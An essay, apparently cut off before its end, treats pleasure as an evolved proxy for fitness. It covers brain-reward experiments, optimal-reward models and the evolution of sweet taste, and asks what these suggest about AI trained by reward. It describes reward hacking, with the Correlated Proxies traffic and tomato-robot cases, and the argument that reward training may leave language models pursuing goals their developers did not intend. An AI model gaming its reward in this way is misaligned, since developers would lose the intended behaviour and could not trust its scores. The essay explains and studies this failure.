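# Pleasure as an evolved proxy for fitness, and what it predicts for AI trained by reward

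## What it means to call pleasure a proxy

A rat drinks sugar water because it tastes good. It licks its lips, as monkeys, apes and human infants do at the same taste, and goes back for more. It isn't trying to leave descendants and doesn't know what they are. Rats like sugar because, over many generations, those that liked it took in more energy and left more young than those that did not. Pleasure is a *proxy* for fitness in the sense that animals pursue what is pleasant, and doing so usually leads to reproductive success.

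Some writers on artificial intelligence treat the evolution of pleasure as a precedent for AI. Developers now train AI models by scoring their behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely, and a model trained this way might come to pursue something that only happened to accompany what its developers wanted. Judging how much the natural history of pleasure predicts about such models requires some biology, some machine learning, and terms that mean the same thing in both.

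### Fitness, proxies and coupling

*Fitness* is the expected contribution of an organism's genes to later generations, including the copies that relatives carry. Relatives count because an animal that feeds its sister's young helps pass on copies of some of its own genes. Because fitness is an expectation, two rats with the same build and habits are equally fit even if a hawk takes one and the other leaves more young. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that fitness is not the number of offspring an individual happens to produce, and that natural selection means differences in reproduction that result from differences in design.

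A *proxy* is a quantity that an animal pursues, or that a training process rewards, in place of a target because the two usually go together. They can diverge even in ordinary life. *Carnal pleasures* (Nummenmaa and van Dillen, 2021) points out that after an overnight fast, a filling meal that tastes bad can lower a person's pleasure while improving their metabolic state.

A proxy is *coupled* to its target when pursuing the proxy harder still raises the target, and *decoupled* when it no longer does. A stronger appetite for sugar gets a rat close to starvation more energy and probably more offspring. If the rat has unlimited syrup in its cage, the same appetite makes it fat instead. Coupling therefore depends on the animal's surroundings and on how hard it is already pursuing the proxy.

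A *reward signal* is the quantity that drives learning, whether or not anyone enjoys it. It can be a signal in a brain or a number that a training program computes.

### What selection favours and what an animal wants

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the standard statement of the difference in 1992 when they wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. An animal executes its adaptations in whatever situation it meets, whether or not they still help. Tooby and Cosmides' next sentence, which LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* also quotes, explains that selection cannot fit an individual organism's behaviour to the specific situation it is in. Selection works only on averages over past lives.

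Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) makes the same point by distinguishing the cause, shape and consequence of a taste bud. The cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and had children. The shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes the animal want more of that kind of food. The consequence depends on the available food, and where chocolate is cheap, the consequence may be worse health and fewer children. Only the shape is physically present in the animal, and the purpose people read into it is a summary of the cause.

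Taste does not track fitness itself. If it did, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than any food our ancestors encountered, and it draws a stronger response than fruit does. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus.

"Proxy" describes a relation between pleasure and fitness that a biologist sees from outside. A manager who tracks sales calls as a stand-in for revenue knows about the revenue and can drop the measure when it stops working. A rat can't check sweetness against fitness in this way. It does have *lifetime learning*, the changes that its own experience makes, as distinct from those that selection makes across generations. A rat that falls ill after a sweet drink can come to find that drink disgusting. But that correction comes from nausea, another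 evolved reaction, and not from any count of the rat's offspring.

### Why pleasures line up with useful acts

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that this alignment followed from evolution almost as a matter of logic. He defined pleasure as a feeling that a creature tries to bring about and keep, and pain as one it tries to get rid of. A species that sought out feelings attached to harmful acts would soon die out, so the surviving species must, on average, enjoy what keeps them alive and dislike what kills them. Spencer knew that drunkards and gamblers looked like counterexamples. He explained that feelings suited to one way of life lag behind when that way of life changes, and he thought human life had changed unusually fast.

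Henry Sidgwick objected in *Methods of Ethics* that Spencer defined "injurious" as tending to the decrease or loss of life, but did not keep to that definition in his deduction. Spencer's argument has a larger gap when applied to fitness, because it concerns survival, which is only one part of fitness. Selection can favour pleasure in mating and feeding young even though both use energy and can shorten an animal's life.

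Spencer's argument also assumes that feelings affect behaviour. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James attacked the "automaton theory", which held that feelings accompany events in the brain but change nothing. T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which has no influence on the engine. If Huxley was right, selection could never have matched pleasure to what benefits an animal, since an animal that loved being burned would behave like one that hated it. James reckoned that an animal that enjoyed suffocation would live four or five minutes if the enjoyment moved it to put its head under water. But if feelings had no effect on behaviour, he saw no reason why breathing should not be agony. He took the observed fit between pleasure and benefit as evidence that feelings do affect behaviour. He granted many exceptions, including drunkenness, but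 thought they involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal.

A follower of Huxley can reply that the brain state, not the feeling that accompanies it, causes the behavior, though it is then puzzling why good feelings accompany useful states. We can call pleasure a proxy without settling this, because doing so requires only the weaker claim that the internal state we call pleasure, felt or not, changes what the animal does.

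### Three findings about reward in the brain

Experimental work on that state owes much to a misplaced electrode. In the early 1950s, James Olds, a psychologist new to brain surgery, was working with Peter Milner in Montreal when he put an electrode in a rat's brain well forward of their target. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) recounts that the rat was loose on a table top and kept returning to the corner where it had been standing when Olds switched on the current. Olds recognised this as learning by reward. He and Milner moved the test to a box with a bar that the rat could press, and published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

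*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) later reported how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Rats that got nothing for pressing it did so about 25 times in the first hour, more or less by accident, and at most five times an hour after that. With the electrode at the most effective site, the rate reached 7,000 an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To get more stimulation, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet. They tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate to eat. The effect varied with the site. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, in the forebrain, pressed 1,000 times an hour in one-hour sessions but only 1,000 times in total when given a full day.

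The current provided no food and produced no offspring, so the reward signal was completely cut off from anything that serves fitness. It is less clear whether the signal was also pleasure. Norgren recalls that psychologists in the 1950s treated reinforcement as synonymous with reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. But a pedal count measures how hard an animal will work for something, not how much the animal enjoys it.

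Later research asked what a reward signal in the brain consists of, and the leading answer is *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Behavioural experiments had already pointed that way. In the 1960s Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the new cue, apparently because the outcome no longer surprised them. Psychologists call this blocking. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built the idea into an algorithm, temporal difference learning, whose error term is

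δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come from a given situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ raises V(now), and a negative δ lowers it. When juice worth 1 arrives unexpectedly, V is 0 beforehand, so δ is 1. After many repetitions in which a light comes before the juice, V has already risen to 1 by the time the juice arrives, so δ is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The positive δ now occurs when the light comes on, because nothing predicts the light.

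In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many neurons in the macaque midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave very much like δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the recorded cells fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues provided causal evidence by using light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats at the right moment. The rats then learned about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it.

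Later findings don't fully fit this account. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved, and found that it also tracked errors in predicting the cues. "Dopamine is the brain's reward signal" is therefore only a useful approximation. "Dopamine is pleasure" is less accurate still, because a sip of juice that a monkey fully expects presumably still tastes good, yet most of these dopamine cells do not respond to it.

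The most direct evidence on pleasure separates *liking*, the pleasure taken in a thing, from *wanting*, the motivation to get it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts both words in quotation marks when they refer to measurable reactions, which may or may not come with a conscious feeling. Experimenters measure "liking" by facial reactions. Rats, for example, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

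Kent Berridge at first believed that dopamine produced pleasure, and expected the lip-licking to fade when experimenters removed dopamine, but it didn't. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts that rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but still showed normal liking when sugar solution ran into their mouths. Rats with raised dopamine pursued and ate more food without liking it more. Results in humans are similar. Parkinson's patients with depleted dopamine gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were too apathetic to seek them out. In another experiment, cocaine users kept choosing a button that delivered a very weak dose over one that delivered salt water, while insisting that both were worthless.

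Liking seems to depend on much smaller patches of tissue. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a 2015 review, describes injections of an opioid drug at many points in one part of the rat brain. The drug tripled liking reactions to sugar only when injected within a region of about one cubic millimetre, but it raised food intake to between two and eight times the usual amount at every point tested.

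It is less clear how often wanting and liking separate in a healthy animal. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally works through the value of the reward, and that the known splits often come from artificial interference with dopamine or from conditions such as addiction. This limits the finding, but the brain can still produce either state without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Olds's rats, for example, certainly wanted the current but may not have liked it.

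### How reward trains a language model

A language model produces text piece by piece, and a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, fixes how likely each next piece is. Developers first train it to predict existing text. Reward training usually comes afterwards and runs in a loop:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as a question to answer or a bug to fix, and the model produces several outputs.
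2. A scorer gives each output a number. The scorer may be an automatic check, for instance whether the code passes its tests, or it may be a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict which outputs people would prefer.
3. The program adjusts the weights so that outputs with better scores than usual become more likely and outputs with worse scores become less likely.
4. The loop starts again with new tasks.

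In the simplest version, the change to the weights is proportional to (score − baseline) × ∇ log p(output). The baseline is the expected score on that task, and ∇ log p(output) is the direction to move the weights to make that output more probable. The difference between score and baseline resembles a reward prediction error because both belong to the theory of reinforcement learning.

The score normally goes to the training program, which uses it to adjust the model's weights slightly. The model finishes its output before the score is computed, and the score does not usually appear in anything the model reads. When people use the finished model, there is usually no score.

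Natural selection favoured only fitness, yet it produced animals that want sweetness, sex and play, which merely tended to lead to fitness. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training by reward will likewise produce models that want things that merely tended to lead to high scores, and that those things may be far from what the developers intended.

Pleasure, reward signal and fitness are different things, though people most often go wrong at this stage by treating them as one. Fitness is an expectation about gene copies, and no animal ever receives it. Pleasure is a state of the animal, which a rat can have with almost no dopamine left. The number in step 2 is a reward signal because it drives learning, but its existence doesn't show whether a model likes it, wants it or has any notion of it. The argument "Evolution rewards us with pleasure, so a model that gets rewards will want them"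 uses "reward" in two senses, first for pleasure and then for the training signal.

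## Why selection rewards proxies, and how to test whether one still works

Selection produced animals that enjoy sugar, rather than only reproductive success, because an animal has to learn from its rewards within one lifetime and fitness is very hard to learn from. Models from economics and computer science show that a reward for the right intermediate steps can yield more offspring than a reward for offspring. An animal that enjoyed only reproductive success would, however, stop enjoying syrup once syrup began to reduce its number of offspring, and it would soon lose interest in Olds's pedal. A proxy can track its target well in everyday life and still fail completely when an animal pursues it hard.

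### Fitness comes too late and too rarely

Reward makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before. Suppose a female rat felt pleasure only when she gave birth. In the three weeks since mating she would have eaten, drunk, hidden and explored thousands of times, and she would have only one burst of pleasure from which to learn which of those acts had helped. Temporal difference learning can gradually credit the earlier steps that led to an outcome, but it needs many repetitions, and a rat has few litters.

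Small numbers are a problem even without the delay. Suppose that 25% of pups survive when their mother eats one food and 20% when she eats another. That difference would matter a great deal to selection, but an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,100 pups on each diet, more than any rat has. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) summarises a model of this problem by the economist Arthur Robson. Robson's agents have to learn from experience which foods are useful where they live, and if they value only descendants, their sample is too small to learn from.

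Selection doesn't have this shortage, because it acts on many animals over many generations. A taste for a nutrient can therefore reflect a statistical fact that no single animal could have discovered, and that taste rewards the animal at every meal.

### The optimal reward problem

Researchers who build learning programs usually write the reward themselves and then ask how well a program learns from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead treated the reward as the thing to find. Their problem has four ingredients:

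- an agent A, which learns from reward by some fixed method
- a set R of possible reward functions, each of which turns the agent's situation into a number
- a range of environments, with a probability P for each
- a fitness function F, which scores the history h of a whole lifetime

A later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the optimal reward r* as

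r* = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

The optimal reward function is the one that gives agents the highest average score on F. To find the average for a reward function r, we put an agent in a randomly drawn environment E, let it learn from r throughout its life, score that life with F, and repeat this many times. The agent learns only from r, not from F.

R always includes the *fitness-based reward*, which translates F directly. If fitness is the number of children, this reward could be one unit at each birth and zero otherwise. Because the search includes this candidate, the optimal reward by definition can never do worse than it. This doesn't show whether any other reward does better, or by how much.

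### The hungry-thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues looked for an answer in a very small simulated world. It is a grid of 6 × 6 squares, which walls with gaps in them divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions vary from one environment to the next but stay the same throughout an agent's life. The agent can move, eat or drink, and three rules govern its body:

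1. Eating removes hunger for one time step. Each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness.
2. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.
3. A thirsty agent cannot eat.

Water adds nothing to fitness directly. An agent that never drinks, however, soon can't eat at all.

The researchers let reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. That gives four situations, and by trying different values between −1 and 1 for each they arrived at 3,240 reward functions. They tested every one of these over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best was this:

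| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The upper row is the important one because the agent spends nearly all its life hungry. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step. The fitness function has no such penalty, yet every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. The penalty makes drinking improve the agent's reward immediately, whereas without it the agent has to discover that drinking, then walking across the grid, then eating leads to a reward.

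The size of the penalty also mattered. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value gave an advantage. Some reward functions made the proxy too strong, even in a world of 36 squares. They kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but these agents did not eat often enough.

The worst fitness-based rewards were positive for eating and zero the rest of the time. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that loses a little at every hungry step comes to rate the actions it has tried below those it hasn't, and so tries something else. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect. A reward can therefore help by making the agent explore, separately from the goal it gives the agent.

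Because they designed this world so that water would be useful in every environment, we cannot infer from their results how large the advantage is in nature. But the results do show that rewarding something that is not part of fitness can produce more fitness than rewarding fitness itself. The reward function captured what was true in every environment, that an agent must drink in order to eat, and each agent learned where the food and water were, which differed between environments.

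That division helps explain why selection would shape rewards instead of fixing behaviour directly. A built-in route to the water would fail whenever the water was in a different corner. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, a 2020 study that built on this framework, found that learned rewards carried over well to environments that worked differently, and even to agents that learned by a different method.

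Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, question whether maximising a single number describes an animal's motives well. They point out that body temperature, acidity and similar variables have lethal limits, and argue that a bodily drive is less a quantity to maximise than a minimum to satisfy. For example, an animal stops drinking once it has had enough. The grid-world agent's thirst is similar, because the penalty disappears once it drinks, but the optimal reward problem doesn't require rewards to work this way.

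### Rewards that evolve

Singh and colleagues found their best reward by trying every candidate, which nature cannot do. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already shown in 1991 how simulated evolution could shape a reward. Each of their agents inherited two neural networks, which are adjustable programs loosely modelled on nerve cells. An *evaluation network* turned the agent's situation into a single number, and an *action network* chose what to do (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021, *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*). The evaluation network's output guided changes to the action network during the agent's life, but the evaluation network itself changed only between generations, through mutation and selection.

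This is similar to how an animal inherits a liking for sugar and learns where to find it. An agent with a badly matched evaluation network learns as readily as any other, but it learns the wrong things and leaves fewer descendants.

Evolved rewards sometimes end up close to the target. Muszyński and colleagues ran a search of this kind on the video game Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth. The reward could be on or off in each of three regions of the screen, which gives eight possibilities. When the goal was to win points, the surviving reward was on only while the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, which is practically the same as rewarding the score itself. When the goal was to keep rallies going, the surviving reward was on while the ball was in play but also while it was behind the opponent, which a designer would probably not have chosen. Points in Pong come quickly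 and often enough for an agent to learn from them directly, but births do not.

In nature, what counts as fit behaviour also changes over time. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward aligned with evolution when maximising it leads the agent to maximise its fitness. Selection slowly produces this alignment, but fit behaviour depends on what other animals do, and they are evolving too. In their account, the evolution of reward therefore has no clear end point. Even a proxy that selection has refined for a long time may suit the conditions of some generations ago better than today's.

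### Better planners gain less from a proxy

If a proxy helps because the learner is limited, a less limited learner should need it less. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Their agent is a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer cares only about how many worms the bird eats.

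The bird chooses its moves by looking ahead a fixed number of steps, and the researchers varied that number from 0 to 9. For each depth, they searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating a worm and one for doing something the bird had not recently done in the same place. They compared this mixture with the worm reward alone.

A bird that looked no steps ahead moved at random whatever its rewards were, so the mixture made no difference. It also made no difference to a bird that looked eight or more steps ahead, because that bird could see a path to the worm from anywhere in the grid, and a reward for worms alone already produced the best possible behaviour. Between those extremes the mixture helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. A bird that cannot see as far as the worm needs a reason to leave its corridor, and a reward for novelty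 provides one.

Memory matters as well as planning. In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. When it was rewarded only for eating worms, it ate fewer than one per 100,000 moves, while a bird that moved at random ate about 600. With the best mixture of rewards, which gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, it ate about 7,450. An agent that kept proper track of where the worm might be ate about 11,530. The novelty reward thus made up for most of the worms lost to poor memory, even though the bird's picture of its world remained wrong.

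Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from having a reward different from its designer's. They do not prove this, and their first experiment confirms it only for one tiny environment. The conjecture is about which reward a designer should choose, so it does not show that existing agents outgrow their proxies as they become more capable. An agent that already pursues novelty will not necessarily stop when its planning improves, and it may instead become better at finding novelty.

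### Pleasure as a correction for mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar conclusion from economics, but they specify more exactly how much pleasure selection should attach to an act. In their model, an animal can take or leave an option, such as food that a rival is guarding. It succeeds, meaning it lives long enough to breed, with probability *p* if it takes the option and *q* if it leaves it. The animal uses a fixed rule to estimate these probabilities from rough signs alone. Δ is the true difference, *p* − *q*, and δ is the animal's estimate of it.

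The animal values success at 1 and the act of eating at *y*, whatever comes of it. It eats when

y + δ > 0

If the animal judged its chances correctly, the best value of *y* would be zero. It would eat when eating improved its prospects and would need no pleasure in the food. If it misjudges them, the best *y* satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The expression on the left is the true average difference between eating and not eating when the animal is undecided. The best pleasure makes the animal undecided exactly when the two really are equally good.

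In one of their examples, an animal always knows *p*, its chance of success if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it doesn't eat, *q*, is always ⅓, but its estimate of *q* is random, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When it thinks that eating and not eating are equally good, eating raises its chance of success by ⅙ on average. The best value of *y*, the pleasure of eating, is ⅓, so the animal should enjoy food enough to eat even when it believes that eating lowers its chance of success by anything less than ⅓. It succeeds 50% of the time with no pleasure in eating, about 52.5% with the best amount of pleasure, and 55.6% with perfect knowledge, so pleasure makes up a little under half of the difference between ignorance and perfect knowledge.

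The pleasure of an act therefore measures only the part of its value that the animal would otherwise overlook, and only when the animal is close to undecided. Even a vital act can need no pleasure if the animal already understands what will result.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes an animal's tastes instead of improving its understanding because a mutation can far more easily make the animal like carrots slightly more than build in knowledge of vitamin A and what it does for the body. They estimate that a summary of present knowledge about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do. Their formal argument assumes that the animal applies a single rule to every kind of evidence. They admit this is unrealistic, but maintain that any real animal's judgement must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it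 meets. The resulting pleasures guide descendants well only to the extent that descendants make the same mistakes as their ancestors.

### A definition of a proxy that fails

All these models explain why a proxy works in the conditions that shaped it. To tell whether it still works we need a test, and computer scientists who study badly chosen rewards have supplied a precise one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from what they call a base policy, which is simply the ordinary way of behaving, before anyone tries to maximise the proxy. Their definition has two parts:

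- A quantity is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the target across the situations and actions that ordinary behaviour produces.
- *Reward hacking* occurs when behaviour optimised for such a proxy achieves less of the target than ordinary behaviour did. If the best possible way of maximising the proxy has this result, the proxy is *hackable*.

The first part excludes quantities that nobody would have mistaken for the target, such as its exact opposite. Maximising the opposite would certainly reduce the target, but it was never a proxy. Under the second part, a proxy fails only if it leads to worse results than before, so mediocre results alone don't count as failure.

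Their leading example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The target is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars drive as people normally do, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a program that maximises average speed makes them block the ramps onto the motorway. Average speed rises because traffic on the motorway flows freely, but the drivers on the ramps never reach their destinations.

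Laidlaw and colleagues compared ordinary behaviour with behaviour optimised for the proxy in several simulated tasks. The scores below measure the true target, and higher is better. Each task has its own scale.

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy optimised | Target optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Counts average speed, not journey time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
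| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | Also pays for standing where all the tomatoes look wet | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In each task, the proxy correlated with the target under ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy led to worse results on the target than ordinary behaviour did. The same thing happened to a language model trained against a small reward model. The researchers mostly picked tasks already known for reward hacking, so the table shows that the definition fits the cases people had in mind, but not how common such failures are.

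### Six foods

An invented example with small numbers shows how a proxy can pass the first part of the definition and fail the second. A forager lives among five equally common foods:

| | Food 1 | Food 2 | Food 3 | Food 4 | Food 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Energy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Sweetness is a useful but imperfect guide to energy, with a correlation of 0.8. A forager that always takes the sweetest food gets 4 units of energy, compared with an average of 3 from eating at random and 5 from choosing the fourth food.

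If a sixth food with a sweetness of 8 and no energy, much like a low-calorie sweetener, makes up 1% of what the forager meets, the correlation falls only to about 0.67. A forager that eats at random is barely affected and averages 2.97, but one that always waits for the sweetest food now eats only the sixth and gets no energy.

Most animals are neither random nor quite so single-minded. Suppose a forager looks over several foods, drawn at random, before each meal and eats the sweetest. The more foods it looks over, the harder it is pursuing sweetness:

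| Foods looked over before each meal | Average energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 3.70 |
| 30 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1.46 |

Sweetness is coupled to energy up to about five foods and decoupled beyond that. But the forager does worse than a random eater only from about thirty foods onwards, which is where reward hacking begins under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Between five and thirty foods, a biologist who compared sweet-seeking foragers with random ones would correctly conclude that a sweet tooth still helps, but would be wrong to predict that a stronger one would help more.

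A correlation between a proxy and fitness in ordinary conditions doesn't prove that the proxy will still track fitness when an animal pursues it strongly. Treating it as proof is the most common mistake at this step. The correlation averages over everything the animal normally meets, so a food that makes up 1% of encounters can barely affect it. But an animal that pursues the proxy strongly seeks out the extremes, and that same food can become its whole diet.

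A weak correlation doesn't prove that a proxy has failed, either. If the energies of the five foods were 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5, the correlation would be only 0.6, lower than it was with the useless sixth food, but a forager that always took the sweetest would get 5 units, the most available. The forager's success depends on how much energy the very sweetest foods contain, and the correlation is a poor measure of that.

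It does offer some protection to a forager that stays close to ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under ordinary behaviour, and χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. For the forager that picks the sweeter of two foods, χ² is about 0.32, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.30 units of energy. The actual gain is 0.60. For the forager that eats only the sixth food, χ² is 99, and the guarantee is useless. The theorem also requires that anything the new behaviour can lead to was already possible under ordinary behaviour. If the sixth food were entirely new, even a strong correlation in past experience would guarantee nothing about it.

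### How biologists measure the same thing

Field biologists have their own version of this test, although they seldom describe it in these terms. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed measuring natural selection by regression, which means fitting the line or curve that best predicts one quantity from another. As Svensson (2023) explains in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, the researcher divides each animal's fitness by the population average and relates the result to its traits. For a single trait *z* the equation is

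W = α + βz + ½γz² + error

W is the animal's relative fitness and α is a constant. The slope β shows whether animals with more of the trait have higher fitness, and γ shows whether the relation curves. If β is positive and γ is negative, more of the trait helps, but by less and less.

Ideally, W would be calculated from each animal's lifetime number of offspring. Researchers can collect such counts for only a few species, usually long-lived vertebrates that they can mark and follow. For other species, they use one component of fitness, such as survival. Luck affects every individual count, but the regression averages over many animals, so chance deaths add to the error term without biasing the slope.

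Lande and Arnold tried the method on house sparrows that Hermon Bumpus had collected after a winter storm in the 1890s, some dead and some alive. With each trait measured in standard deviations, the slopes for body size ran from −0.27 to −0.52, so a bird one standard deviation larger than average had a relative fitness 27% to 52% lower. Among bugs that Arnold gathered on the shore of Lake Michigan after another storm, the slopes ran from −0.74 for wing length to 0.58 for the size of the thorax. Few biologists at the time expected selection to be so strong. Lande and Arnold suggested that it may come in short bursts, with little or none in between. If so, a slope measured after one storm may not hold for an ordinary year.

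To test whether a pleasure is still coupled to fitness, a biologist could take *z* to be how hard an animal works for sugar and W to be its relative number of surviving offspring. This would be a better test than correlating the sweetness of foods with their energy, because *z* measures the pursuit itself. A positive slope of W on *z* would mean that, in this population, animals that work harder for sugar tend to leave more offspring.

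Such a slope can still mislead. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, a 1987 paper on the method, warns about unmeasured factors that affect fitness and about traits so closely correlated that the regression can't separate them. Rats that live beside an orchard might work harder for sugar because they have learned they can find it there, and raise more young because the orchard shelters them from hawks. The slope would be positive even if the sugar didn't improve their fitness.

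Even with perfect data, a regression describes only the range of animals and conditions in the sample. In the six-food world, the best-fitting straight line predicts about 0.64 more units of energy for each extra unit of sweetness. At a sweetness of 8, it predicts 6.2 units, more than any real food provides, but the sixth food, which is that sweet, provides none. To find out what happens outside the sampled range, a researcher has to make animals pursue the proxy harder than they normally do, or give them more extreme things to pursue, and then measure the target directly.

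## Taste: sweetness, salt and energy

We know more about what happens when animals get more extreme things to pursue for taste than for any other pleasure, because researchers can feed chocolate, milkshakes and artificial sweeteners to mice and people and measure the results. But they nearly always measure calories, weight and blood chemistry, and rarely offspring.

### How cats lost sweet taste and hummingbirds regained it

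Mammals taste sugar through a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. A related receptor, made of T1R1 and T1R3, responds to amino acids and produces the savoury taste, umami. Cats can taste umami but show no interest in sweetness. The review *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that cats can't tell sugar water from plain water, and that their taste nerves respond to salt, acid, bitterness and amino acids but not to sugar.

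Li, Li and colleagues (2005) traced cats' indifference to sugar to a broken gene in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*. The cat's gene for T1R3 was intact, but its gene for T1R2 lacked 247 letters of DNA. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so the cell would misread everything after the gap and soon reach a premature stop signal. The resulting protein would be cut short, and its last 40 amino acids would not resemble any part of the dog, human, mouse or rat version.

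Cats do not seem to make even that. The researchers searched cat taste tissue for the gene's messenger RNA with more than 70 probes and found none. They also used an antibody designed to bind to the protein, which labelled taste cells in rats but not in cats. Six unrelated cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion, so it probably goes back to their common ancestor, roughly ten million years ago.

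A gene stays in working order only while animals with broken copies leave fewer young. A broken sweet receptor does little harm to an animal that eats only meat, so further damage can build up, and the cat's gene does contain several more false stop signals. Li and colleagues could not establish whether the gene broke before or after the ancestors of cats gave up plants. The evidence therefore doesn't show that selection removed sweetness from cats because they had no use for it.

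Other species support the link with diet, though not perfectly. According to *A Matter of Taste*, a review of lost taste genes, several lineages of meat-eaters independently lost the sweet receptor, but the ferret and the Canadian otter still have an intact gene for it. *Expansion of sweet taste receptor genes in grass carp* lists sea lions, bottlenose dolphins and vampire bats among the mammals that lost the receptor. It also reports that the grass carp, a fish that evolved to eat plants, gained extra copies of the receptor genes.

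Hummingbirds are better evidence that selection can build a taste as well as let one decay. Birds have no T1R2 gene, which *The avian taste system* connects with their descent from meat-eating dinosaurs. Yet hummingbirds live on nectar and strongly prefer sugar. In *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds by transformation of the ancestral umami receptor*, Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014) tested the savoury receptors of several birds in cultured cells. The chicken's receptor responded to amino acids, while the hummingbird's responded to sugars. The researchers then made hybrids of the two and identified 19 amino acids in the hummingbird's receptor that could together make the chicken's respond to sugar. Wild hummingbirds drank readily from feeders that held sugars but quickly rejected aspartame, a sweetener that does not activate their receptor.

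*Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* later showed that the hummingbird's receptor still responds to amino acids as well as sugars, so the birds did not have to give up one taste completely for the other.

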